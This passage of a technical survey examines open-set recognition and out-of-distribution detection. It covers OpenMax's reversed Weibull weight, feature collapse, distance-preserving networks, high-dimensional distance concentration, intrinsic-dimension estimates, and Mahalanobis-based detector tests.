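3. For a new input, rank the classes by activation and take the top $\alpha$. For the class ranked $i$, use the distance to its mean and its fitted Weibull to compute $P_i$, the estimated probability that the input is an outlier for that class.
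4. Multiply the class's activation by the weight
$$\omega_i=1-\frac{\alpha-i}{\alpha}\,P_i.$$
5. Add up the activation removed from all these classes and give it to an extra class, "unknown".
6. Apply softmax to the full list. Reject the input if "unknown" comes first or if the highest probability is below a threshold $\epsilon$.

Suppose $\alpha=10$ and the top class is "cat", with an activation of 20 and a Weibull probability of 0.8. The weight is $1-0.9\times0.8=0.28$, so the cat score falls to 5.6 and the other 14.4 moves to "unknown". If the remaining activations are near zero, softmax gives "unknown" a probability above 0.999. In this case, "unknown" scores higher than "cat" once the Weibull probability exceeds 5/9.

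### A weight printed backwards

The formula above follows Bendale and Boult's description in words, but the one in their algorithm is different. In place of $P_i$ they print $e^{-(d/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$, where $d$ is a distance. That is the Weibull probability of a value larger than $d$, or $1-P_i$. The two versions treat a top-ranked activation of 20 in opposite ways:

| $P_i$ | Kept and moved, as described | Kept and moved, as printed |
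|---|---|---|
| 0 (a typical cat) | 20 and 0 | 2 and 18 |
| 0.8 | 5.6 and 14.4 | 16.4 and 3.6 |
| 1 (nothing like a cat) | 2 and 18 | 20 and 0 |

A system built from the printed formula would reject typical cats and accept the strangest inputs. Bendale and Boult make the same reversal in their proof. They state that $1-\omega_i$ falls with distance, which is true of the printed formula, but $1-\omega_i$ is the share that goes to "unknown" and should rise.

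This is almost certainly a slip in the notation, because their published scores fit only the version in words. A real photograph of a baseball kept its probability of 0.94, while the probability for an artificial image that softmax had labelled "baseball" fell from 1.0 to 0.00. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) repeats the slip, first writing the weight correctly as "WeibullCDF" and then setting it equal to the same wrong exponential on the next line. *C$^2$T-OpenMax* describes the intended direction.

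### What the theorem needs

Correcting the formula doesn't fully repair the theorem. Bendale and Boult's proof relies on their earlier result about weighted sums of fading scores. But OpenMax multiplies its fading weights by raw activations, which can be negative or grow without limit.

Take ten known classes with $\alpha=10$, and an input with an activation of 100 for "cat" and −100 for each of the other nine. Suppose the input lies so far from every class mean that all the Weibull probabilities are practically 1. "Cat" keeps 10 of its activation, and the other 90 goes to "unknown". The classes ranked second to ninth transfer between 80% and 10% of their −100, a total of −360. "Unknown" therefore ends up at −270 and the highest of the other classes at −20, so softmax gives "cat" a probability of almost exactly 1. Multiplying all ten activations by a thousand widens the gaps. The acceptance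 region is infinite, even in the space of activations, where the theorem is supposed to hold.

A network could plausibly produce such a pattern. Hein and colleagues showed that scaling up an input to a ReLU network eventually makes each activation change at a constant rate. One activation may rise while the others fall.

If no activations are negative, the theorem's conclusion holds for $\alpha=10$ and Euclidean distance. Far from every mean, "unknown" receives about 90% of the largest activation plus part of the next-largest ones, and its lead over every known class grows with distance.

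The choice of distance matters too. Bendale and Boult combined Euclidean and cosine distance in their main experiment. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) used a version of OpenMax that multiplies the cosine distance by a constant and applies it to the features one layer earlier. Using cosine distance alone brings back the infinite cone from the Extreme Value Machine's ImageNet test.

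### The ImageNet test

Bendale and Boult used an unmodified AlexNet, already trained on the 1,000 classes of the 2012 ImageNet competition, and fitted each Weibull to the 20 largest distances. Of the 80,000 test images, 50,000 belonged to the known classes and 15,000 came from 360 categories that the competition's organisers had dropped after 2010. The other 15,000 were "fooling" images, which a computer search had adjusted until a network labelled them with near certainty, though they look meaningless to people.

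OpenMax reached an F-measure of 0.595. A 1-vs-set machine trained on the same activations reached 0.407, but its slabs make it a weak baseline here. OpenMax got 3,450 more images right (4.3% of the test set) than softmax with the best threshold, which is a stronger baseline, and 9,847 more than AlexNet with no rejection.

OpenMax improves modestly on softmax with a threshold, and the test suited it. Half of the unknown images were fooling images, made by pushing up one class score without adjusting the other 999, so their activation vectors lay far from the class mean. Real photographs of unknown things are harder to reject. In one published example, a picture of rocks had a baseball probability of 0.15 under softmax and 0.17 under OpenMax. Bendale and Boult also recommend using sample images from unknown classes to help choose $\epsilon$, $\alpha$ and the tail size, so the method partly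 depends on assumptions about what unknown inputs look like.

Bendale and Boult, who introduced OpenMax, expect it to miss an unknown species of shark because its activations may resemble those of a known one, so they kept the threshold on probability. They also expect it to miss a hammerhead that an attacker has altered slightly so that the network classifies it as a great white, though OpenMax did reject one altered to be classified as a scuba diver. In 2017, Boult's group reported that inputs made to match a target's features fooled OpenMax.

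### From features back to inputs

Bendale and Boult's theorem limits open space risk "as measured in the AV feature space", where AV stands for activation vector. They measured it there because an altered image can be almost identical to a training photograph pixel by pixel, so distance in pixel space can't expose it. They looked for a layer in which unknown and altered images become outliers. The theorem doesn't address whether such a layer exists, which depends on the network.

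Let $f$ be the function that turns an input into features, and let $A$ be the acceptance region in feature space. The system accepts every input in

$$f^{-1}(A)=\{x: f(x)\in A\}.$$

This set can be infinite even when $A$ is small, as it was when a linear transformation discarded dimensions. A single ReLU unit outputs $\max(0,x)$, so if the system accepts outputs from 0 to 1, it accepts every input from minus infinity up to 1. Larger networks also lose information. A ReLU network that turns 150,000 pixel values into 1,000 scores is linear within each of its regions, so inside any region at least 149,000 independent directions of change leave all 1,000 scores unchanged.

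Real pixels have a limited range, so even a classifier that accepts every image accepts only a finite volume of pixel space, and proving that this volume is finite isn't useful. A learned network can break the bound through $M$, the cap on the density of unknown inputs in feature space, which now depends on the network. If the network maps a tenth of all unknown inputs to a single accepted point, no finite $M$ exists, and the system accepts at least 10% of unknown inputs however small $A$ is.

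### How training folds unknown inputs onto known ones

A network can map inputs unlike the training data into the same part of feature space as the training data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) credits Joost van Amersfoort and colleagues with naming this problem feature collapse.

Ordinary training can produce it. Suppose every training cat is near (3, 0) and every dog near (−3, 0), where the second number measures how much an object looks like it has wings. Training corrects each first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. The second input is always zero, so the weights that multiply it are never corrected. If the developers also apply weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights a little at every step, those weights drift towards zero. An airplane at (3, 5) then gets the same features as a cat at (3, 0).

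Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, proved a general version for training data from a single domain, such as X-rays. They divide an input into class features $x_y$, which determine the label among the training classes, and domain features $x_d$, which show that the picture is an X-ray at all, and they assume that the two are independent. They model training as minimising

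$$I(x;z)-\beta\,I(z;y),$$

where $z$ is the network's representation, $y$ is the label, and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term charges for everything the network keeps about the input, and the second rewards what helps predict the label. Domain features add to the charge and earn no reward, so the ideal solution has $I(x_d;z)=0$. It keeps nothing about them.

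Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real training compresses less than this ideal. The mutual information in the theorem also describes only the training inputs, all of which are X-rays. A network could ignore every such difference among X-rays and still map a photograph of a handwritten digit to an unusual point in the learned space. The theorem shows that the network has no incentive to keep digits apart from X-rays, but it doesn't prove that the network will map them to the same place.

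In the tests they often did collide. Networks trained on medical images had an FPR@95 of 53% on handwritten digits, which no person would confuse with a scan. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't prevent the problem. A pretrained network that was further trained on a single domain had an FPR@95 of 38.9% on inputs from other domains. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) also describes a severe loss of dimensions in the features of networks trained on one domain.

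Feature collapse is hard to notice. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares networks on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes and finds that they perform equally well with and without collapsed features, so test accuracy can't reveal the collapse. Open space risk can't reveal it either. If training squeezes all the cats into one spot in feature space, a tiny ball accepts every cat and the measured risk is close to zero, even if the airplanes are in the ball too. A better rejection rule on top of the network doesn't help, because, as Bisgin and colleagues point out, methods applied after training cannot undo an overlap between known and unknown classes in the features. That limit applies to OpenMax and to newer related methods such as *GHOST*, which models each class's features with a Gaussian distribution and has no tail size to choose.

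### A proof with a different open space

In *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition*, Jang and Kim (2020) responded by replacing the softmax layer with a small ReLU network for each class. Each network ends in a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns that class's score $z$ into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other classes. An input can therefore score low for every class. Each network also learns equally from members and non-members of its class.

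Jang and Kim prove that a threshold can reduce open space risk to zero, but only after redefining open space. They explain that only a few simpler models have scores that fade in every direction. They instead require the score to fall only as a point moves against the direction of the network's weights, and they apply this requirement separately in each region where the network is linear. They define open space as the points that the network rates positive but scores more than a margin $r$ below every training example of the class.

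Under this definition, a point with a high score is never in open space, wherever it lies. Suppose the training cats are at 2, 3 and 4 on a line, and the cat score of any point is the sigmoid of its position. The lowest training score is 0.88. With a margin of 0.05, open space contains only points that score below 0.83, so a system that accepts only scores above 0.85 has zero open space risk. It still accepts every point beyond 1.73, including the airplane at +10, which scores 0.99995. Scheirer and colleagues introduced open space risk to exclude this kind of half-line.

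The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Jang and Kim tested the method on handwritten characters, faces and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It usually had a higher F-measure than OpenMax. On the photographs, the softmax-based methods did slightly better when openness was only about 6% or 11%, but Jang and Kim's method overtook them as the share of unknown classes grew. The features of known and unknown classes also differed more than in a softmax network. Learning separately from non-members evidently helps the network keep useful information, but the proof does not guarantee this for a new unknown class.

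### Tighter clusters and shorter features

Another approach changes the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Dhamija and colleagues' entropic open-set loss trains the network to give each background example equal probabilities for all the known classes. Their Objectosphere loss also pushes the feature vectors of background examples towards length zero and those of known examples above a minimum length. If the last layer has no constant terms, a feature vector of zero gives every class a logit of zero, so all the probabilities are equal. But the method otherwise has the same weakness as a background class. Bisgin and colleagues found that the entropic loss improved almost every rejection method they added afterwards, including OpenMax, but that most combinations still did poorly on classes unlike those in the background set.

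Other losses pull each class's features towards a centre, which is meant to leave more empty space for unknown inputs. Standard training already does this if it continues long enough, an effect called neural collapse. The features of each class shrink to their mean, and the means of $C$ classes spread out evenly in a space of $C-1$ dimensions, which is a single line for two classes such as cats and dogs.

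Researchers disagree about whether pulling features into tight clusters helps. *C$^2$T-OpenMax* adds a constraint that pulls features to their centres before it fits the Weibulls. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, a widely used loss of this kind, makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Papers also differ on what a 2022 study by Haas and colleagues shows. *Don't Collapse Your Features* cites it as finding that scaling feature vectors to a fixed length brings on neural collapse early and improves detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites it as finding that features close to neural collapse harm detection and that the scaling partly makes up for this. Tight clusters surely help if unknown inputs stay outside them, but a loss computed only on known classes can't ensure that.

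Sharma and Mourya (2026), in *Beyond the Simplex*, have since proved a real bound for networks of this type. The designer fixes one target point, or prototype, for each class before training. The score of an input is its distance to the nearest prototype divided by its average distance to the others, and the system accepts it if this ratio is at most some $\theta$ below 1. Very far away, all the distances are nearly equal and the ratio approaches 1, so the system rejects. More exactly, if $A_j$ is the average distance from prototype $j$ to the others, every accepted point lies within

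$$\frac{\theta A_j}{1-\theta}$$

of some prototype. With prototypes for cats at +3 and dogs at −3 and $\theta=0.5$, this distance is 6. On the cats' side, the system in fact accepts everything from +1 to +9, and it rejects the airplane at +10, whose ratio is 7/13, or 0.54.

Unlike Jang and Kim's result, this one needs no new definition of open space. It holds for any set of distinct prototypes, but it still concerns only features. Sharma and Mourya add a bound on false acceptances that shrinks exponentially as the number of feature dimensions grows, provided that the features of unknown inputs point in all directions about equally. In 101 dimensions, fewer than four in a million such inputs would point within 60 degrees of a given prototype. But the main difficulty is feature collapse, in which unknown inputs point the same way as known ones, and the bound assumes that this doesn't happen.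 In Sharma and Mourya's experiments, the ratio usually did worse than scores based on nearest neighbours or logits.

### Networks that preserve distance

A more direct remedy stops the network from mapping different inputs to the same features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues did this in 2020 with DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), which scores an input by its distance to each class's centre. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP, which ends the network with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows away from its training data. The paper's theory divides the input space into known and unknown parts, much as open set recognition does.

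Both methods aim for a bi-Lipschitz network, one that limits how far it can shrink or stretch any distance:

$$K_L\lVert x-x'\rVert\;\le\;\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert\;\le\;K_U\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The lower limit extends the guarantee from features back to inputs. Suppose the system accepts an input only if its features lie within $\rho$ of some training example's features. By the left-hand inequality, the input then lies within $\rho/K_L$ of that training example. The accepted region is therefore bounded in input space as well as in feature space, and the system rejects any input farther than $\rho/K_L$ from every training example.

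Developers have two main ways to encourage this, according to *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023). A gradient penalty, the method in DUQ, adds a cost during training when the output responds too weakly or too strongly to small changes in the input. Spectral normalisation, the method in SNGP, limits the most that each layer can stretch a distance. On its own that controls only the upper limit. The lower one comes from residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that $f(x)=x+g(x)$. If $g$ never stretches a distance by more than a factor $L$ below 1, then

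$$\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert\ge\lVert x-x'\rVert-\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert\ge(1-L)\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

For a stack of $n$ such blocks, the lower limit is $(1-L)^n$, which shrinks quickly as $n$ grows. With $L=0.5$ and ten blocks it is about 0.001, so an acceptance radius of 2 in feature space guarantees only that the input lies within 2,048 of a training example. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with values from 0 to 1, no two images are more than 55.4 apart, so the guarantee excludes no image. With $L=0.1$ that distance falls to 5.7, which would exclude many images, but each block can then change its input only slightly.

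In practice, developers give up the guarantee. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) observes that most of this work allows $L$ to exceed 1 because this gives better results. Image networks also reduce a picture's resolution as they process it, which merges images that differ only in fine detail. The paper does prove that, under mild conditions, residual blocks preserve distances between blurred versions of the inputs. Any continuous function that turns 150,000 numbers into 1,000 gives some different inputs the same output, so a true lower limit could hold at best for a restricted set of inputs, such as natural photographs.

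*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that the constraint reduced feature collapse, mostly because of the residual connections, while training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent it. But keeping more information can also lower performance, as it did on coloured digits when the architecture forced a network trained on plain digits to encode colour. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* also argues that a small upper limit packs the features closer together and can make the collapse worse.

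Even a perfect lower limit would preserve only the distance that the designer chose. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that spectral normalisation corresponds to Euclidean distance between inputs and that a suitable distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. Moving a photograph of a striped cat sideways by one stripe's width changes a large share of its pixels, so a network that preserves pixel distance has to keep the two pictures apart. A photograph of a lynx in the cat's original pose may be closer to the first picture than the shifted one is. Later work has extended the technique, but choosing a suitable distance is still difficult. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) adds a bi-Lipschitz penalty to neural processes, which learn to predict a function from a few of its values. It uses activation functions such as leaky ReLU, which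 shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero.

### Two spaces instead of one

Yang and colleagues add a second network instead of constraining the specialised one. Their first stage uses DinoV2, an existing network trained on many kinds of images, which they leave unchanged. This stage measures how far a new input is from its nearest neighbours in the training data and rejects the input if the distance exceeds a cut-off that 99% of the training examples fall within. Inputs that pass go to a detector that uses the specialised network's features. The system therefore accepts an unknown input only if it resembles the training data in both networks' feature spaces.

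They report that this repairs the failure on inputs from other domains, and the separate results show why. A nearest-neighbour detector using only the unchanged general features had an FPR@95 of 0.9% on such inputs. On unknown classes from the same domain, its FPR@95 was 79.7%, worse than the 61.8% of a network trained on the domain. The first stage will stop a handwritten digit sent to an X-ray system, but it will usually pass an X-ray of a disease missing from the training data. The second stage then has to recognise the disease as unknown using features trained to tell the known diseases apart.

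## What happens to distance and volume in thousands of dimensions?

Suppose the known data fill a ball of radius 1 in a feature space with $d$ dimensions, and a classifier accepts everything out to a radius of 1.1. The volume of a ball is proportional to its radius raised to the power $d$, so the share of the accepted volume that is open space is

$$R=1-1.1^{-d}.$$

In two dimensions this ratio is 17%. In 16 dimensions, the number of features in the Extreme Value Machine's letter test, it is 78%. In 4,096 dimensions, the number of features in the same method's ImageNet test, it differs from 1 only in the 170th decimal place.

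| Extra radius accepted | 2 dimensions | 16 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 98% |
| 1% | 2% | 15% | 100% |
| 10% | 17% | 78% | 100% |
| 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, a classifier that extends 1% beyond the radius of the known data gets the same ratio as one that doubles the radius, because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds both ratios to exactly 1. Scheirer and colleagues proposed minimising the sum of open space risk and weighted training error, but if the risk is 1 for every candidate, the sum ranks the candidates by training error alone. Keeping the ratio below 0.9 in this space would require a margin of less than 0.06%.

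The 2019 ratio, which divides by the accepted volume near the training data, has no upper bound. It is about $3.5\times10^{169}$ for the 10% margin and $10^{1233}$ for the doubled radius, so it still ranks the two classifiers correctly, but it's hard to see how anyone would choose an acceptable limit on that scale. Taking the $d$th root would make the numbers readable, but it would only recover the radius, which the designer already knew.

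By the same arithmetic, if the known cats fill the unit ball evenly, 98% of them lie within 0.001 of its edge. A classifier that stops at a radius of 0.999 therefore rejects 98% of new cats, while one that extends to 1.001 accepts a region that is 98% open space. Nobody can locate the edge of a class from examples precisely enough to avoid both errors.

If the whole feature space is a ball of radius 2, the accepted region, which extends to radius 1.1, fills only about one part in $10^{1063}$ of its volume. The chance of a mistake is at most this share multiplied by the concentration factor. That factor is 1 if unknown inputs are evenly spread, but here it could be as high as about $10^{1063}$. The bound therefore depends almost entirely on how we assume the unknown inputs are spread.

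### When distances become nearly equal

Rules based on distance have a related problem. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, studied databases that look up the stored item most similar to a new one. Let $D$ be the distance from a new point to a random data point, and let $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$ be the distances to the nearest and farthest of a fixed number of data points. They proved that if, for some $p>0$,

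$$\lim_{d\to\infty}\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{D^{p}}{\mathbb{E}[D^{p}]}\right)=0,$$

then for every $\epsilon>0$,

$$\lim_{d\to\infty}\Pr\big(D_{\max}\le(1+\epsilon)D_{\min}\big)=1.$$

The condition is that the spread of the distances becomes negligible compared with their average. Each value of $D^p$, divided by the average, then approaches 1. Because the number of data points is fixed, the smallest and largest of these values also approach 1, and so does their ratio.

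Independent features usually meet the condition. Suppose every feature of a cat varies independently, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two cats is a sum of $d$ squared differences, one per feature, with an average of $2d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8d}$. The standard deviation divided by the average is $\sqrt{2/d}$, which is 100% in two dimensions and 2.2% in 4,096. In 4,096 dimensions, two random cats are about 90.5 apart, with a standard deviation of about 1. Out of a million training cats, the farthest from a new cat is only about 10% farther away than the nearest.

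The condition can hold even when the features aren't independent. In one example from Beyer and colleagues, each feature equals half the previous one plus fresh noise. They simulated a million data points with this kind of correlation and a million with independent, uniform features, and the two sets behaved almost identically. With independent features, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only about four times as far in 20 dimensions.

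Structured data can preserve the contrast between near and far points in high dimensions. When every feature depended on the same two underlying variables, the points lay on a flat plane, and the contrast survived even with 100 features. Tight clusters also preserve it, because a new point inside a cluster is much closer to that cluster's members than to anything else. However, Beyer and colleagues require a guarantee that the new point falls in or very near a cluster. Without one, choosing the nearest cluster becomes as unstable as choosing the nearest point.

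Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger argue in *Efficient Approximation of Nearest-Neighbor Queries over Large Databases* that the case against nearest neighbours rests on overly restrictive assumptions, and they present a search method that exploits the statistical structure of the data. Their method suits a search engine whose queries resemble its stored items, but a classifier that must reject unknown inputs can't assume that those inputs will share the structure of its training data.

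Even so, distances can be nearly equal and still reveal an unknown class. In the 4,096-dimensional example, suppose airplanes differ from cats by half a standard deviation in every feature. The typical distance from an airplane to a cat is 96 instead of 90.5. This 6% increase is more than five times the spread of the distances, so a threshold between the two values works well. If airplanes instead differ by five standard deviations in a single feature, such as having wings, the typical distance rises by only 0.14, and random variation in the other features hides the increase. Euclidean distance can therefore fail to detect a large difference in one feature even when it can detect small differences spread across thousands.

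### Covering a region with examples

Many of the rules that limit open space risk accept only inputs that fall within balls around training examples, so they need enough balls to cover the places where new inputs from known classes will appear. Comparing volumes shows that covering a ball of radius $R$ with balls of radius $r$ takes at least $(R/r)^d$ of them in $d$ dimensions. If the small balls have half the radius of the large one, that is at least 4 in a plane, 65,536 in 16 dimensions and $10^{1233}$ in 4,096. With a million training examples in 4,096 dimensions, the small balls could cover the large one only if their radius were at least 99.7% of its radius.

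This growth also drives the sample bound that Garov and Chaudhuri proved for unknown inputs more than a distance $\tau$ from all known ones. They call the required number of examples polynomial, which is true when the number of dimensions is fixed, but the requirement grows exponentially as dimensions are added. For known data with a diameter below 5 and $\tau=1$, the formula gives about 33,000 examples in two dimensions and $5\times10^{28}$ in 16. In 4,096 dimensions, the proof needs about $10^{11494}$ cubes to cover the data.

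A better proof could lower these figures, but not by enough. A ball with a diameter of 5 can hold at least $1.25^d$ points that are all 2 or more apart, which is about $10^{397}$ points in 4,096 dimensions. Garov and Chaudhuri's argument about isolated spots applies to these points, so if some hold known inputs and the rest hold unknown ones, an algorithm with fewer than a third as many examples as there are points can't guarantee a low risk. The guarantee has to cover this worst case, even though real data are presumably easier.

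### Outside the convex hull

A classifier might try to fill the gaps between its training examples by accepting their whole convex hull. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that new points in more than about 100 dimensions almost never fall inside it. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly in a ball. As $d$ grows, the hull of $N$ such points almost certainly contains a new one if

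$$N>\frac{2^{d/2}}{d},$$

and almost certainly misses it if $N$ is smaller. At $d=100$ the threshold is about $10^{13}$ points, and at $d=4{,}096$ it is about $10^{613}$.

To test learned features, they used ResNet18, an image network that produces 512 features, and checked how many ImageNet test photographs fell inside the hull of a million training photographs. The share was 90% with ten randomly chosen features, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Using all 512 could not raise the share, since a point inside the full hull stays inside when some features are dropped.

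Balestriero and colleagues conclude that successful networks extrapolate nearly all the time, so being outside the hull is no sign that a network will fail. The hull is therefore a very poor boundary for deciding when to decline. The zero-risk procedure for convex known data accepts only points inside this hull, so on these features it would reject at least 99% of ordinary test photographs, including many that the network labels correctly.

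Garov and Chaudhuri describe a case in two dimensions where this rule fails. If nearly all the known inputs lie on the edge of a disc, the hull of any finite sample contains almost none of the other known inputs. This requires an unusual distribution in a plane, but in thousands of dimensions an evenly filled ball has much the same effect because most of its volume is near its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also points out.

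### Too tight or too loose

In the earlier example of a million training cats with 4,096 independent features, a classifier could accept everything within some fixed radius of a training cat. A new cat is usually about 86 away from the nearest training cat, so a radius of 85 rejects almost every new cat, while a radius of 88 accepts almost every one. The larger radius is only 3.5% longer, but the ball around each training cat has about $10^{62}$ times the volume.

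A designer who wants the system to answer at all will choose a threshold of about 88, which also accepts many inputs that aren't cats. The point where every feature takes its average value is about 64 from a typical training cat, closer than the cats are to one another, although no cat is near that point. Suppose an unknown class has features with the same averages as the cats' but half the variation. Its members are about 72 from a typical cat, so the classifier accepts them all. Such classes are plausible, since Dhamija and colleagues found that unknown inputs tend to have shorter feature vectors than known ones. A separate check on vector length would detect them, but a rule based only on distance from the training examples can't.

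In this example, any radius small enough to exclude those inputs makes the system decline nearly every cat, including cats it would have labelled correctly.

### Surfaces with fewer dimensions

The usual reply is that real features don't fill the space. If a camera circles a car, each photograph may have 150,000 pixel values, but the camera's angle alone determines them all, so the photographs lie along a curve. More generally, the manifold hypothesis is that real data lie on or near a surface whose intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it, is far smaller than the number of features.

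Balestriero and colleagues anticipated this reply, and showed that a low intrinsic dimension doesn't put new points inside the hull. Whether they fall inside depends instead on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data. For example, if the training cats lie on a circle, a new cat between two neighbours on that circle is outside their hull, even though the circle's intrinsic dimension is 1.

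In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) answered that one should measure position along the surface. On the circle, the new cat's angle does lie between the angles of its neighbours. To find such coordinates in real networks, Bonnasse-Gahot trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. For small networks trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, four to eight numbers could replace 128 features without losing accuracy. In those coordinates, most test images fell inside the training hull. Closeness to training examples also predicted correct answers better than being inside the hull did, which is some support for using distance to decide when to decline.

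Estimates for larger models are also low:

- *SeeSE3* (2026) measured image networks on views of three-dimensional scenes, for which the theoretical dimension is 6. The estimates were 10.8 for DINOv3 and 9.6 for CLIP.
- Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, studied 28 open-weight language models answering multiple-choice questions. They found that the features lie near low-dimensional surfaces, with estimates that rise to a peak in the middle layers and then fall towards the output.
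- *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found peaks of about 19 to 22 in six language models, or 1–3% of the available dimensions.

If these figures are right, the ratio can again distinguish a small margin from a large one, because a 10% margin gives an open share of 61% in ten dimensions and 85% in 20. Covering a 20-dimensional ball with balls of half its radius takes at least about a million of them, which is comparable to the size of a large training set, so the covering argument no longer rules out any practical number of examples. With the same diameter and gap as before, the formula for $\tau$-separated data would still require about $10^{36}$ examples in 20 dimensions.

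### How far can the estimates be trusted?

Most of these estimates come from comparing distances to near neighbours. A common method, TwoNN, uses the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours:

$$\hat d=\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{r_2(x_i)}{r_1(x_i)}\right]^{-1}.$$

The estimate is roughly 10 if the second neighbour is usually about 10% farther away than the first, and roughly 20 if it is about 5% farther. The method thus estimates dimension from distance concentration, but the result depends on the procedure. On the same DINOv3 features that gave 10.8, *SeeSE3* reports 7.9 from a method that uses more neighbours.

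*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) raises a more serious objection. Common estimators give values that are too low, and the error grows drastically as the true dimension rises. The paper also proves that the estimates don't follow the true dimension from layer to layer. Most network layers can stretch distances only by up to a fixed factor. A function with that property can't turn a curve into a filled square, so the true dimension can't increase across these layers. Yet the estimates typically rise through the early layers. They must therefore be measuring something else, and Schulte and Rügamer suggest it is how evenly the features vary across directions.

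They also point out that a language model reads finite sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary. The possible sequences can be listed, so their features form a list of separate points, and such a set has an intrinsic dimension of zero. Any surface through those points is an idealisation that the analyst has to choose before measuring a volume on it.

The estimate also depends on how far from each point one looks. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, compared nouns and prepositions in Qwen3-8B, a language model with 4,096 features. In natural text, nouns had the higher estimated dimension, but the sample contained over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind, with 400 contexts per word, prepositions had the higher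 estimated dimension.

They explain the reversal by counting neighbours. The model's features for one word in different contexts tend to form a cloud. If the estimator uses the 128 nearest neighbours and the sample has 400 examples of each word, the neighbours can all come from one cloud, so the estimate describes how the features of a single word vary. If there are only four examples of each word, most neighbours belong to other words, and the estimate describes how the words are arranged. A designer would therefore need the dimension measured at the scale of the acceptance radius, which may differ from the published figure.

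### What the surface leaves out

Even an exact intrinsic dimension would describe only the known data. Unknown inputs need not lie on the same surface, so the system must limit how far from the surface an accepted input can be. Suppose the cats lie near a flat, 20-dimensional surface in a space of 4,096 dimensions, with a little scatter in the other 4,076 directions. Rejecting everything off the surface would reject the cats too. If the designer sets the limit 10% beyond the scatter, the accepted volume grows by a factor of $1.1^{4076}$, or about $10^{169}$. Nearly all of the accepted volume is then open space, as it was for the ball.

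The system could instead ignore distance from the surface and give every input the coordinates of the nearest point on it. The volume would then depend on only 20 dimensions, but an airplane far from the surface could get the same coordinates as a cat, as happens when a linear transformation discards a feature. Feature collapse can also put the airplane on the cats' surface before this step, and a low intrinsic dimension then partly reflects information the network has discarded.

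Measuring along the surface is still worthwhile because, with 10 or 20 effective dimensions, a large training set can cover a class at least coarsely, and distance still separates near points from far ones to some extent. But the proofs about acceptance regions hold for every possible unknown input, while a bound measured on the surface applies only to unknown inputs that lie on it, and there is no way to tell from the known data how many will.

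## How well do distance-based detectors find unfamiliar inputs in tests?

Researchers can't tell from the known data how many unknown inputs will fall near it in feature space, so they keep some classes out of training and use those as the unknowns. In one test, Li and colleagues trained a small image network, ResNet-18, on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. It labelled about 95% of new pictures from these classes correctly. They then gave it pictures of dogs and scored each one by its distance from the known classes. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats.

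The score was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a gap in units of how much the known data vary in that direction. Let $v$ be an input's feature vector, $\mu_c$ the mean of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together within the classes. The squared distance to the nearest class is

$$\min_c\,(v-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu_c).$$

Mahalanobis distance divides the gap in each direction by the known data's standard deviation in that direction, so a gap of 4 counts as 2 where the standard deviation is 2 and as 8 where it is 0.5. A cut-off on this distance accepts inputs within an ellipsoid around each class mean. The acceptance region is therefore finite, as the theorem about compact abating probability models requires, but the unfamiliar dogs fall inside it and the detector accepts them.

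### How much of the error is unavoidable?

A detector can fail because the features don't separate known from unknown inputs, or because it measures distance badly. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both known and unknown photographs. A real detector never gets examples of the unknown ones. The known photographs came from ImageNet's thousand classes. The unknown ones came from ImageNet-OOD (other categories in the wider ImageNet database), Textures, and iNaturalist (plants and animals).

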